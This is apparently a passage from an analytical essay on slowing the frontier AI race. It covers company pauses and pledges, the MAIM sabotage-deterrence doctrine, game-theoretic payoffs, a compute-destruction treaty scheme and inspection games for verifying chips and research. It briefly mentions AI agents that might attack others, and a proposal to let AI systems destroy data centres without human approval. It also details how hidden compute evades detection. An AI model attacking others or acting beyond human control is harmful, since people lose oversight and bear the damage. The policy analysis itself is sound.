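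OpenAI's pauses did not depend on an agreement with its rivals. After the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, which covered training of its latest models. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, though he noted that the companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, because its agents might have attacked someone else and the company would have had to answer for it. The pauses are therefore evidence that a developer will slow down after a frightening failure, but only weak evidence that it will do so in exchange for its rivals' restraint.

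### Amodei's proposal and the reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly because of the growing use of AI to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

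Amodei proposed that outside evaluators have employee-like access to each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and also promised to admit evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither his reply nor Altman's endorsed the whole plan.

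Altman's promise is a small example of reciprocity, since one company moved first and its closest rival matched it on the same day. Matching was fairly easy, because an evaluator does not slow anything down. Fudenberg and Koh still think such evaluators could be valuable. If they report on internal research, they shorten the lag *L*, and companies can sustain pacing at lower hazards. This works only if rivals learn what the evaluators find. An evaluator who reports unsafe practices only to the company's own board may prevent an accident, but gives competitors no reason to trust the company.

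Such openness could discourage rivals from slowing down, as an early result shows. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. No agreement forbade this speedup, but a rival that had adopted a grim trigger in September would have taken it as a reason to race.

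In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin says the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. If assurance would be enough, the game is instead a stag hunt, or a prisoner's dilemma that both expect to play many times. Martin also points to pressure from investors, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, a more costly signal than an endorsement.

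The governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei had acknowledged that some coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

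### The White House Accord and the November proposals

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Gan's calculation suggests that audits without a speed limit would not slow the race, even if companies agree to them jointly. The audits could help companies cooperate later if the auditors told each signatory how fast the others were moving, but a promise to control risks inside one's own company does not require auditors to share that information.

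In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the leading developers agree on a limit based on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that they would not train models beyond the agreed level until they could understand and monitor them well enough. OpenAI's figures put GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the company's latest models below 0.8, where lower is better. A common number would make it clearer what counts as a breach, which is necessary for any threat of retaliation. But Pachocki did not name a first limit, and he conceded that better reasoning techniques can make a model more able without changing its score. Companies could therefore keep to the limit and go on racing. *AI #196*, by thezvi, records new models from both OpenAI and Google in the same weeks.

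Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of unilateral restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At twice last year's pace, a developer that stopped completely for six weeks would lose as much progress as it would have lost in 12 weeks a year earlier. The actual loss is smaller because smaller research projects continue, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)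 notes. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm the new one. In its share prospectus of 26 October, the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. This makes the delay more likely to be real, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble. But a delay that rivals cannot check does little to reassure them. It is also unclear how much restraint costs a company in the stock market. AI shares fell after Amodei's first essay, but Anthropic's rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the second. Funds that track a share index had to buy Anthropic's shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

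A few hours after the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, even if its example also makes them more careful. Amodei's usual defence is that a company at the front can set standards for the rest. Both effects are plausible, but the events of 2026 do not show which is larger. OpenAI copied Anthropic's evaluators within a day, but it might have built its models just as quickly if Anthropic had never existed.

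Amodei no longer relies on voluntary restraint. He wrote that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". Anthropic would wait longer if its rivals had to wait too. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, but according to Tech Trenches, it wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

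## Deterring a rival's superintelligence project by threat of sabotage

A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked before responding if its submarines would survive to retaliate. Waiting may not work against a rival building the first superintelligence, because that system might let the rival disarm every other country. If it did, no one could retaliate afterwards, and the rival would know this before starting. A threat can therefore deter the project only if the country making it can act before the project is finished.

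The best-known proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which discourages it from trying.

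### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose

Under MAIM, states respond to a bid for dominance, not to AI development in general. If a state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, its rivals are at its mercy. If the state loses control, everyone is in danger, including its allies. A rival that waits risks its survival in either case, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to act first.

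In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name an "intelligence recursion" as the clearest trigger for sabotage. In a recursion, AI systems do AI research on their own instead of helping human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja think this could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. They worry less about any particular weapon than about how fast the leading state could develop new ones.

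They consider sabotage feasible because advanced AI projects are hard to hide and hard to protect. The hardware costs billions of dollars and fills large buildings, its supply chain is fragile, and security at most AI companies is lax. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that it needs to keep up with competitors.

An *escalation ladder* is meant to keep the threat from leading to war. States would explain in advance which steps they might take, begin with mild and covert ones, and leave physical attacks as a last resort. A mild step would also warn the rival that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss where the limits lie, open their AI projects to some inspection, and avoid protecting them so heavily that others suspect a bid for dominance.

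Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are describing a situation that already exists. In their view, states able to sabotage a threatening project will consider doing so whatever strategists recommend, and the proposals only make the resulting standoff safer. A reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, their forum post about the paper, objected that it presented things they wanted as inevitable, which could help to bring them about. (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence.)

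In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND from early 2026, Mazarr found that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they would stay ahead, and Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. This suggests that MAIM was still a forecast and did not yet describe how governments behaved. It does not refute the forecast, which concerns what states will do once superintelligence looks close.

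### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM would discourage states from building a weapon, whereas nuclear deterrence discourages them from using weapons they already have. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows how much this difference matters with an example. Suppose building nuclear weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that alone has them can take 2 from its rival. A state that builds alone then gets 1, and its rival gets −2. If both build, each gets −1, and if neither does, each gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both build. Once each side can retaliate, the choice of whether to use the weapons is a stag hunt. The Cold War powers avoided the worse equilibrium of the stag hunt, but they did not escape the prisoner's dilemma, so the long nuclear peace is little evidence that threats can stop a state from building a weapon.

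Efforts to stop nuclear programmes are a closer precedent, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Von Neumann's advice to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb followed similar reasoning. MAIM would use much less force and give the rival a chance to stop, but it would also require a government to act against a country that has not attacked it.

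The forbidden act is much harder to see than a nuclear attack. From outside, a data centre that serves customers may look like one in which AI systems are designing their successors. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival has begun a recursion. Its spies would report one 90 per cent of the time if it had, and 10 per cent of the time if it had not. After such a report, the chance that the recursion is real is

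0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32.

A government that attacked on every report of this quality would be wrong two times in three.

It is harder to compare the certainty of sabotage with that of nuclear retaliation. A threat of sabotage is easier to believe in one respect, because a government facing an unfinished project still has something to save, unlike the victim of a nuclear attack. But the government must act on disputed evidence, and it may start a war that would not otherwise have happened.

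Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence and that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor identifying the attacker, because it works by disrupting a project in advance. A developer that expects sabotage does have a reason to hold back even if it could never identify the culprit. But that uncertainty still matters after the sabotage, because the victim may blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary technical failure for an attack.

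Deterrence also requires that the means of sabotage survive. A submarine at sea can still retaliate however many missiles the enemy builds, but a rival's progress in AI may remove other states' ability to sabotage its project, for example by helping it find and repair weaknesses in its computer systems. The threat could then be weakest when the project is most dangerous. Mazarr adds that a state could prevent the attack altogether by reaching superintelligence before its rival acts, which gives it a reason to hurry.

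Mazarr also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because the superpowers kept the peace by making a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM relies on each side's readiness to strike first. The reversal is only partial, since mutual destruction required cities to stay exposed as well as weapons to stay safe, and MAIM similarly leaves AI projects exposed. But an AI project may be both what a state most wants to protect and, unlike a city, its best means of sabotaging others. If so, the side that strikes first also disarms its rival.

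Finally, each side must know what would provoke a response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines deterrence as "the imposition of costs on some action to make it less attractive". Deterrence requires a clear red line and a credible threat to respond if it is crossed. Abecassis argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. If a government needs three weeks to notice a recursion and two more to decide how to respond, it will be too late to stop one that takes four weeks, but it will have 47 weeks to act against one that takes a year.

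Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line gives more time but also forbids more harmless work, which makes an attack harder to justify. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

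The comparison is not very reassuring. A government can easily refrain from attacking a power grid, and may never have wanted to, but AI companies try to automate more of their research every month and could cross a vague line without noticing. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, and rely on continuing talks to make the line clearer.

### Root's model of mutual sabotage

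In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models what happens when the United States and China can sabotage each other's progress. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He then adds decisive "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds shared catastrophic risks.

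The following payoffs, which are invented and not Root's, show how each change can have the effect he describes. Suppose each country gets 6 if neither sabotages the other. Sabotage lowers the victim's payoff by 4 and raises the saboteur's by 1, because the lead the saboteur gains is worth slightly more than the effort. A country that sabotages alone gets 7 and its victim gets 2. If both sabotage, each gets 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. Each country gets 1 more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and each ends up with 3 less than if neither had.

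A *decisive weapon* would add 5 to the payoff of the country that gets it and subtract 5 from the other's. If neither country sabotages the other, each has an even chance of getting the weapon, so the average payoff is still 6. If both do, neither gets it. But a country that sabotages alone is sure to get the weapon, which raises its payoff to 12 and lowers its victim's to −3. The advantage of sabotage over restraint therefore grows from 1 to 6.

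| | Neither sabotages | Sabotage alone | Both sabotage | Sabotaged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| With a decisive weapon | 6 | 12 | 3 | −3 |
| With the weapon and a shared risk | 6 | 4 | −5 | −11 |

Repetition usually helps cooperation, as it did for developers who could punish one another. In the basic game, a grim trigger can sustain restraint if there is at least a 25 per cent chance of another round. A decisive weapon changes this if its owner can prevent the victim from ever hitting back. Suppose there is always an 80 per cent chance of another round, which makes five rounds on average. Restraint brings 6 a round and is worth 30 in total, while sabotage brings 12 a round and is worth 60. Repetition therefore makes sabotage more attractive, raising the gain from it from 6 in a single round to 30.

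In *pre-emption*, a country attacks because it fears the other side will attack first. Suppose a country can launch an open attack that stops the other from attacking, but retaliation by other means lowers its payoff by 10. Without the weapon, attacking yields 7 − 10 = −3, which is worse than being attacked, so neither country attacks. With the weapon, attacking yields 2, while waiting yields 6 if the rival also waits and −3 if it attacks. A country then does better to attack first if it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to attack, even if both would prefer that neither attacked.

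Shared risk can work in the opposite direction. If the open attack is left out of the game and any sabotage drives AI development into secrecy and haste, the added danger of a catastrophe lowers both countries' payoffs by 8. A country that sabotages alone then gets 12 − 8 = 4, less than the 6 it gets from mutual restraint. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which restraint is the better choice for a country that is more than 75 per cent sure its rival will show restraint too, and an agreement to limit dangerous AI becomes possible.

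The shared risk encourages restraint only because restraint lowers it. If a country also lost the 8 when neither sabotaged, restraint would bring it −2 and sabotage would still bring it 4. The catastrophe term cancels out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs.

In Root's basic game, the two countries actually sabotage each other, and both lose growth. Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to leave ordinary AI development alone and threaten only bids for dominance, so that ideally nobody carries out the threat. Governments must therefore be able to tell ordinary development from a bid for dominance. If a government treats every large AI project as a bid for dominance, the result is the mutual sabotage of Root's basic game.

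### Would the threat deter anyone?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had already argued in 2025 that MAIM's basic threat was not credible, because neither country could disable enough of the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons. A threat of milder sabotage is more credible, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt them. But sabotage that a government would readily carry out may do too little damage to stop a determined rival.

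The RAND critics also asked why a state would give up its project to avoid losing it. By stopping, it loses the project for certain. By going on, it loses the project only if the sabotage works. Let *W* be what success is worth to the state, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *k* whatever sabotage costs it beyond the loss of the project. Going on is worth

(1 − *s*) × *W* − *s* × *k*,

so the threat deters only if

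*s* > *W*/(*W* + *k*).

If *W* is 100 and *k* is 0, no threat short of certain sabotage deters the state. If *k* is 10, because the state loses the money it spent on the project, sabotage must be more than 91 per cent likely to work. If *k* is 50, because the state also suffers wider economic damage, 67 per cent is enough. A state that fears losing control of its own AI has a lower *W* and is easier to deter.

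Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money protecting its project that it could otherwise spend on research. It might also avoid recursion and choose safer methods if it knew rivals objected mainly to recursion. And if it protected its project while refusing to talk, other governments would learn that its intentions were hostile.

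The last point conflicts with what the critics recommend. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and protect its AI industry so that nobody is tempted to attack it. A government that believed in MAIM would see those measures as preparations for a bid for dominance. But a state that left its project exposed to show good will would have to trust its rival not to take advantage.

### Escalation and the life of the regime

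The critics' greatest fear is war. Mazarr quotes a passage from the earlier RAND essay in which each side watches the other with near paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that deterrence by sabotage could lead to military escalation. They still consider carefully designed deterrence a possible alternative to racing, which they think is more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

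Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence, not from MAIM. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack even if nobody had proposed a doctrine, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. They also reject the RAND critics' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the bid for dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Their reply is fair against anyone who compares MAIM with a world at peace, but less convincing against Mazarr, who compares it with mutual promises not to attack. A government that has prepared sabotage and announced when it would use it may find it harder to ignore an ambiguous report than one that has promised not to attack.

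Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that such a regime could last, because AI projects may become harder to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", and Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states have an inspection system they trust.

Even a delay of a few years may be hard to achieve. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates that destroying a country's computing power would set it back by roughly one to five years. In the last year before superintelligence, none of the attacks it considers would gain more than three years. The targeted state can rebuild, and it can seize the computing power left in the country for its leading project. Its researchers also keep what they have learned, as Soviet physicists would have after an American attack. Attacks gain the most time early on, when there is the least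 evidence to justify them.

The result depends on uncertain forecasts of computing power and of how quickly AI speeds up its own development. The threat is also less credible if an attack would only delay the rival's project. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 if the project succeeds, puts the chance of that at 30 per cent, and expects to lose 20 on average by attacking because of the risk of war. If an attack ended the project for good, it would reduce the expected loss from the project by 30, so the government would attack. If the delay only lowered the rival's eventual chance of success to 20 per cent, the attack would reduce that loss by 10, so the government would not attack, and a rival that can do the same calculation has little reason to stop.

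Repeated attacks could delay a rival for longer, but the combined risk would rise with each one. To hold a rival back for ten years with delays of two years each, a government would have to attack five times. If each attack carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, the combined chance would be 23 per cent. The same study finds that a pre-emptive attack would be much harder for China than for the United States, so the deterrence might not be mutual either.

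### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive AGI

The case for MAIM assumes that the loser of the race could not retaliate. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, disputes this in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability, so both sides would keep their second-strike capability.

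A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a country can launch 200 warheads after an attack, and its enemy's AI-designed defences stop each one 99 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is 87 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of stopping them all, the enemy would need defences that stop each warhead about 99.95 per cent of the time, and it could not test them under real conditions before relying on them to protect its cities.

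The calculation assumes that each warhead gets through or fails independently, so it is less reassuring if a superintelligence could disable the whole force at once, for example by cutting the submarines off from their government. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Nobody can test either prediction in advance, and a government that fears being disarmed may act on that fear even if Fearon is right. Nuclear weapons also deter only threats grave enough that a country might believably use them in response. They might prevent an invasion, but not the loss of most of the country's export markets to a rival with much better AI.

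If Fearon is right, a government has less reason to sabotage a rival's project and just as much reason to fear the rival's response. The sensible policy would then be to keep retaliation possible. Mazarr proposes something like this, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect their infrastructure against attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one side control over the other.

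Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than to win or slow it. Resilience works well if progress is gradual. But if recursive AI development did produce a decisive advantage within months, a country that had promised not to interfere might not be prepared enough.

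### The AI Futures Project's version

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast, makes the threat of destruction part of a treaty. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with *AI 2040* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, lists four principles: the two countries prohibit rapid, automated AI research, publish what the most advanced training centres do, let companies in several countries reach similar levels, and keep their progress reversible.

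Reversibility depends on what the plan calls *Mutually Assured Compute Destruction*. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement in which the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also stop working unless the other keeps sending permission. If either country breaks the deal, the other destroys that country's data centres. Hendrycks considers this a special case of MAIM and complained that the plan did not mention his idea. The AI Futures Project then agreed to cite it.

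The treaty supplies some of what MAIM lacks. Both governments agree on the forbidden act, and each knows in advance that it can reach the other's computing power. But the plan also makes the threat more necessary, because a recursion could happen much faster if the deal broke down. The plan pauses improvements in AI software from about 2030 while computing power keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought, a research organisation otherwise sympathetic to the plan, uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes a recursion about five times faster. On that estimate, a recursion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and a day or less if it broke down in 2040.

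A government might therefore have only days to detect a violation and respond. In that time, the violator could copy its new AI systems to a safe place or send troops to defend its data centres. If a third power caught up, each country might also have to rely on a rival to act against it.

Forethought mainly doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages a country from attacking, but here it would discourage the country from enforcing the treaty, because the violator would destroy its data centres in return. Such an exchange would also leave China with about a tenth of America's computing power, down from roughly half. Because the violator could rebuild, both sides would have to destroy chip factories and automated industry as well, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

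Suppose China would lose 30 units from this destruction and 300 from a catastrophe, and sees no other benefit in enforcing the treaty. It should carry out the threat only if doing so lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points. A leader who thought the total risk was 5 per cent would not carry it out, and an American government that knew this could break the treaty. Forethought notes that political leaders change and that public support for a slowdown may fade, so a threat that was credible in 2030 may not be credible in 2036.

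Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more certain, but nobody could stop a response to a false alarm, as with the inflexible war plans of the early 1960s. Even a 1 per cent annual chance of a false alarm would mean about a 10 per cent chance within a decade that the system would destroy much of both economies by mistake.

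Forethought leans towards first holding computing power fixed while letting software improve slowly. Governments could still build more data centres later if software progress proved too dangerous, but they would be very reluctant to destroy ones they had already built. The main drawback is that a secret project could use stolen software, which is easier to hide than a data centre.

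## Checking that a rival keeps an agreement

Two governments may both want a treaty that slows down AI and still have opposed interests over cheating. If one breaks the treaty, it wants to go unnoticed, and the other wants to catch it. The minimax theorem therefore fits inspection much better than the race as a whole. As with the two sites, the inspector should choose part of the plan at random.

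Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, analysed an inspection game in 1962, and Harold Kuhn followed in 1963. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces their interest to monitoring arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes Dresher's version, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The inspected country can count the inspections, and it breaks the treaty at most once.

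### Two periods and one inspection

Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. The country gains 1 if it violates the agreement undetected, loses L if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. The inspector loses whatever the country gains. An inspection always reveals a violation in the same period but never one from an earlier period.

If the inspector has used his inspection in the first period, the country can safely cheat in the second and gain 1. If he has saved it, the country knows he will come, so it complies and gets 0. The table gives the country's payoffs for the choices in the first period.

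| | Country cheats now | Country waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects now** | −L | 1 |
| **Inspector saves the inspection** | 1 | 0 |

A predictable inspector always loses 1. If he is sure to inspect at once, the country waits, and if he is sure to save the inspection, it cheats at once. Let him instead inspect in the first period with probability *p*. Cheating now brings the country −L*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − (L + 1)*p* on average, and waiting brings it *p*. The larger of the two is at its smallest where they are equal:

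1 − (L + 1)*p* = *p*, so *p* = 1/(L + 2).

The country then expects 1/(L + 2) whatever it does. By the same calculation, it can guarantee itself that much by cheating in the first period with probability 1/(L + 2). The game is worth 1/3 to the country when L is 1 and 1/12 when L is 10. The country cheats unnoticed 44 per cent of the time in the first case and 15 per cent in the second.

A heavier penalty makes the inspector less likely to inspect in the first period, because the country has more to fear from an inspection and the inspector can more safely save it for later. Once he uses it, it no longer deters the country.

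### What a penalty can replace

Von Stengel gives a formula for any number of periods and inspections. Applied to a treaty that lasts 12 months, with one possible violation, it gives the country these expected gains:

| Inspections in 12 months | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.18 | Below 0.001 |

Two inspections with a penalty of 10 protect the treaty about as well as six with a penalty of 1.

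A penalty can also make up for inspections that sometimes fail. If an inspection catches a violation only with probability *d*, the two-period game is worth

1/(1 + *d*(L + 1))

to the country, provided *d*(L + 1) is at least 1, so that an expected inspection still deters it. With a penalty of 10, a fall in *d* from 1 to 0.5 raises the country's gain from 0.08 to 0.15. A penalty of 21 would bring it back down.

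All this assumes that somebody can impose the penalty. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to stop others from enforcing them (NIPP 2026). If that made L zero, the two-period game would be worth 1/2 to China, and a caught violation would leave it no worse off than compliance. But the United States could impose some penalties without China's consent, such as resuming its own AI development or tightening its export restrictions as soon as it found a violation.

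In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler revised the game to reflect that a caught violation is bad for the inspector too, because the treaty has failed. Suppose the inspector loses 0.5 if he catches a violation and 1 if he misses it. In equilibrium the country now cheats in the first period with probability 2/3, which makes the inspector indifferent about when to inspect. His expected loss is also 2/3. Neither number depends on the penalty L, so increasing it does not help him.

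Maschler's remedy was to have the inspector announce his probabilities first and commit to a random device, such as a roulette wheel, that the country can check. If he inspects in the first period with a probability slightly above 1/(L + 2), the country does better to comply while he still has his inspection, and it cheats only after he has used it. The inspector's loss falls from 2/3 to about 1/3 when L is 1, and to about 1/12 when L is 10. Without the commitment, an inspector who expected compliance would rather save the inspection, and a country that knew this would cheat. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix how often inspections take place and provide a public random draw.

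### Finding chips and data centres

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes the claim, made by sceptics of an international slowdown, that Washington could not make sure Beijing was slowing down too. Whether Washington could do so depends largely on computing power, because chips and data centres are the only parts of AI development that take up much physical space.

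*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight verification proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips, because very few firms can make the most advanced ones. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. In declared data centres, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run. If inspectors still had doubts, they could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be technically sufficient, but they do not ask whether governments would allow them.

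Undeclared data centres are the weak point. The next table measures their size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size | Power use | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

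The detection limit of about 10 megawatts comes from a single study of a program that searches satellite images. The program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are less useful, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night.

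These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

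Whether a hidden site matters depends on what the treaty forbids. Four of the eight proposals strictly limit the number of calculations in one training run, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would pass the lowest limit in three days but need about eight years to pass the highest. A site with 100,000 would pass the highest in under ten months. A treaty with a lower limit is therefore harder to verify. Verification also gets harder as algorithms improve, because a developer can then reach a dangerous capability with fewer chips.

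### Research that leaves little trace

Algorithms are much harder to monitor than data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cluster that small is less than a thousandth of the size the satellite study could detect, and Scher knows of no method that would reliably find all such clusters. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to learn which ideas are useful.

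Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. He lists 28 methods that might help verify a ban on some kinds of research, and many of them rely on people. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are able to advance the frontier. Governments could interview them and offer whistleblowers money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

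Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance of at least one report is 99 per cent with 500 participants but only 18 per cent with 20. In practice the reports would not be independent, since a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Automation would weaken this method further, because fewer people could report a project if AI systems did the research. However, a government can monitor AI systems much more closely than it could lawfully monitor its citizens.

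### What embedded evaluators add

Satellite images cannot show what an AI model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, who could see even unreleased models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) says that until now outside evaluators have reported inconsistent access and have had days rather than weeks for their tests.

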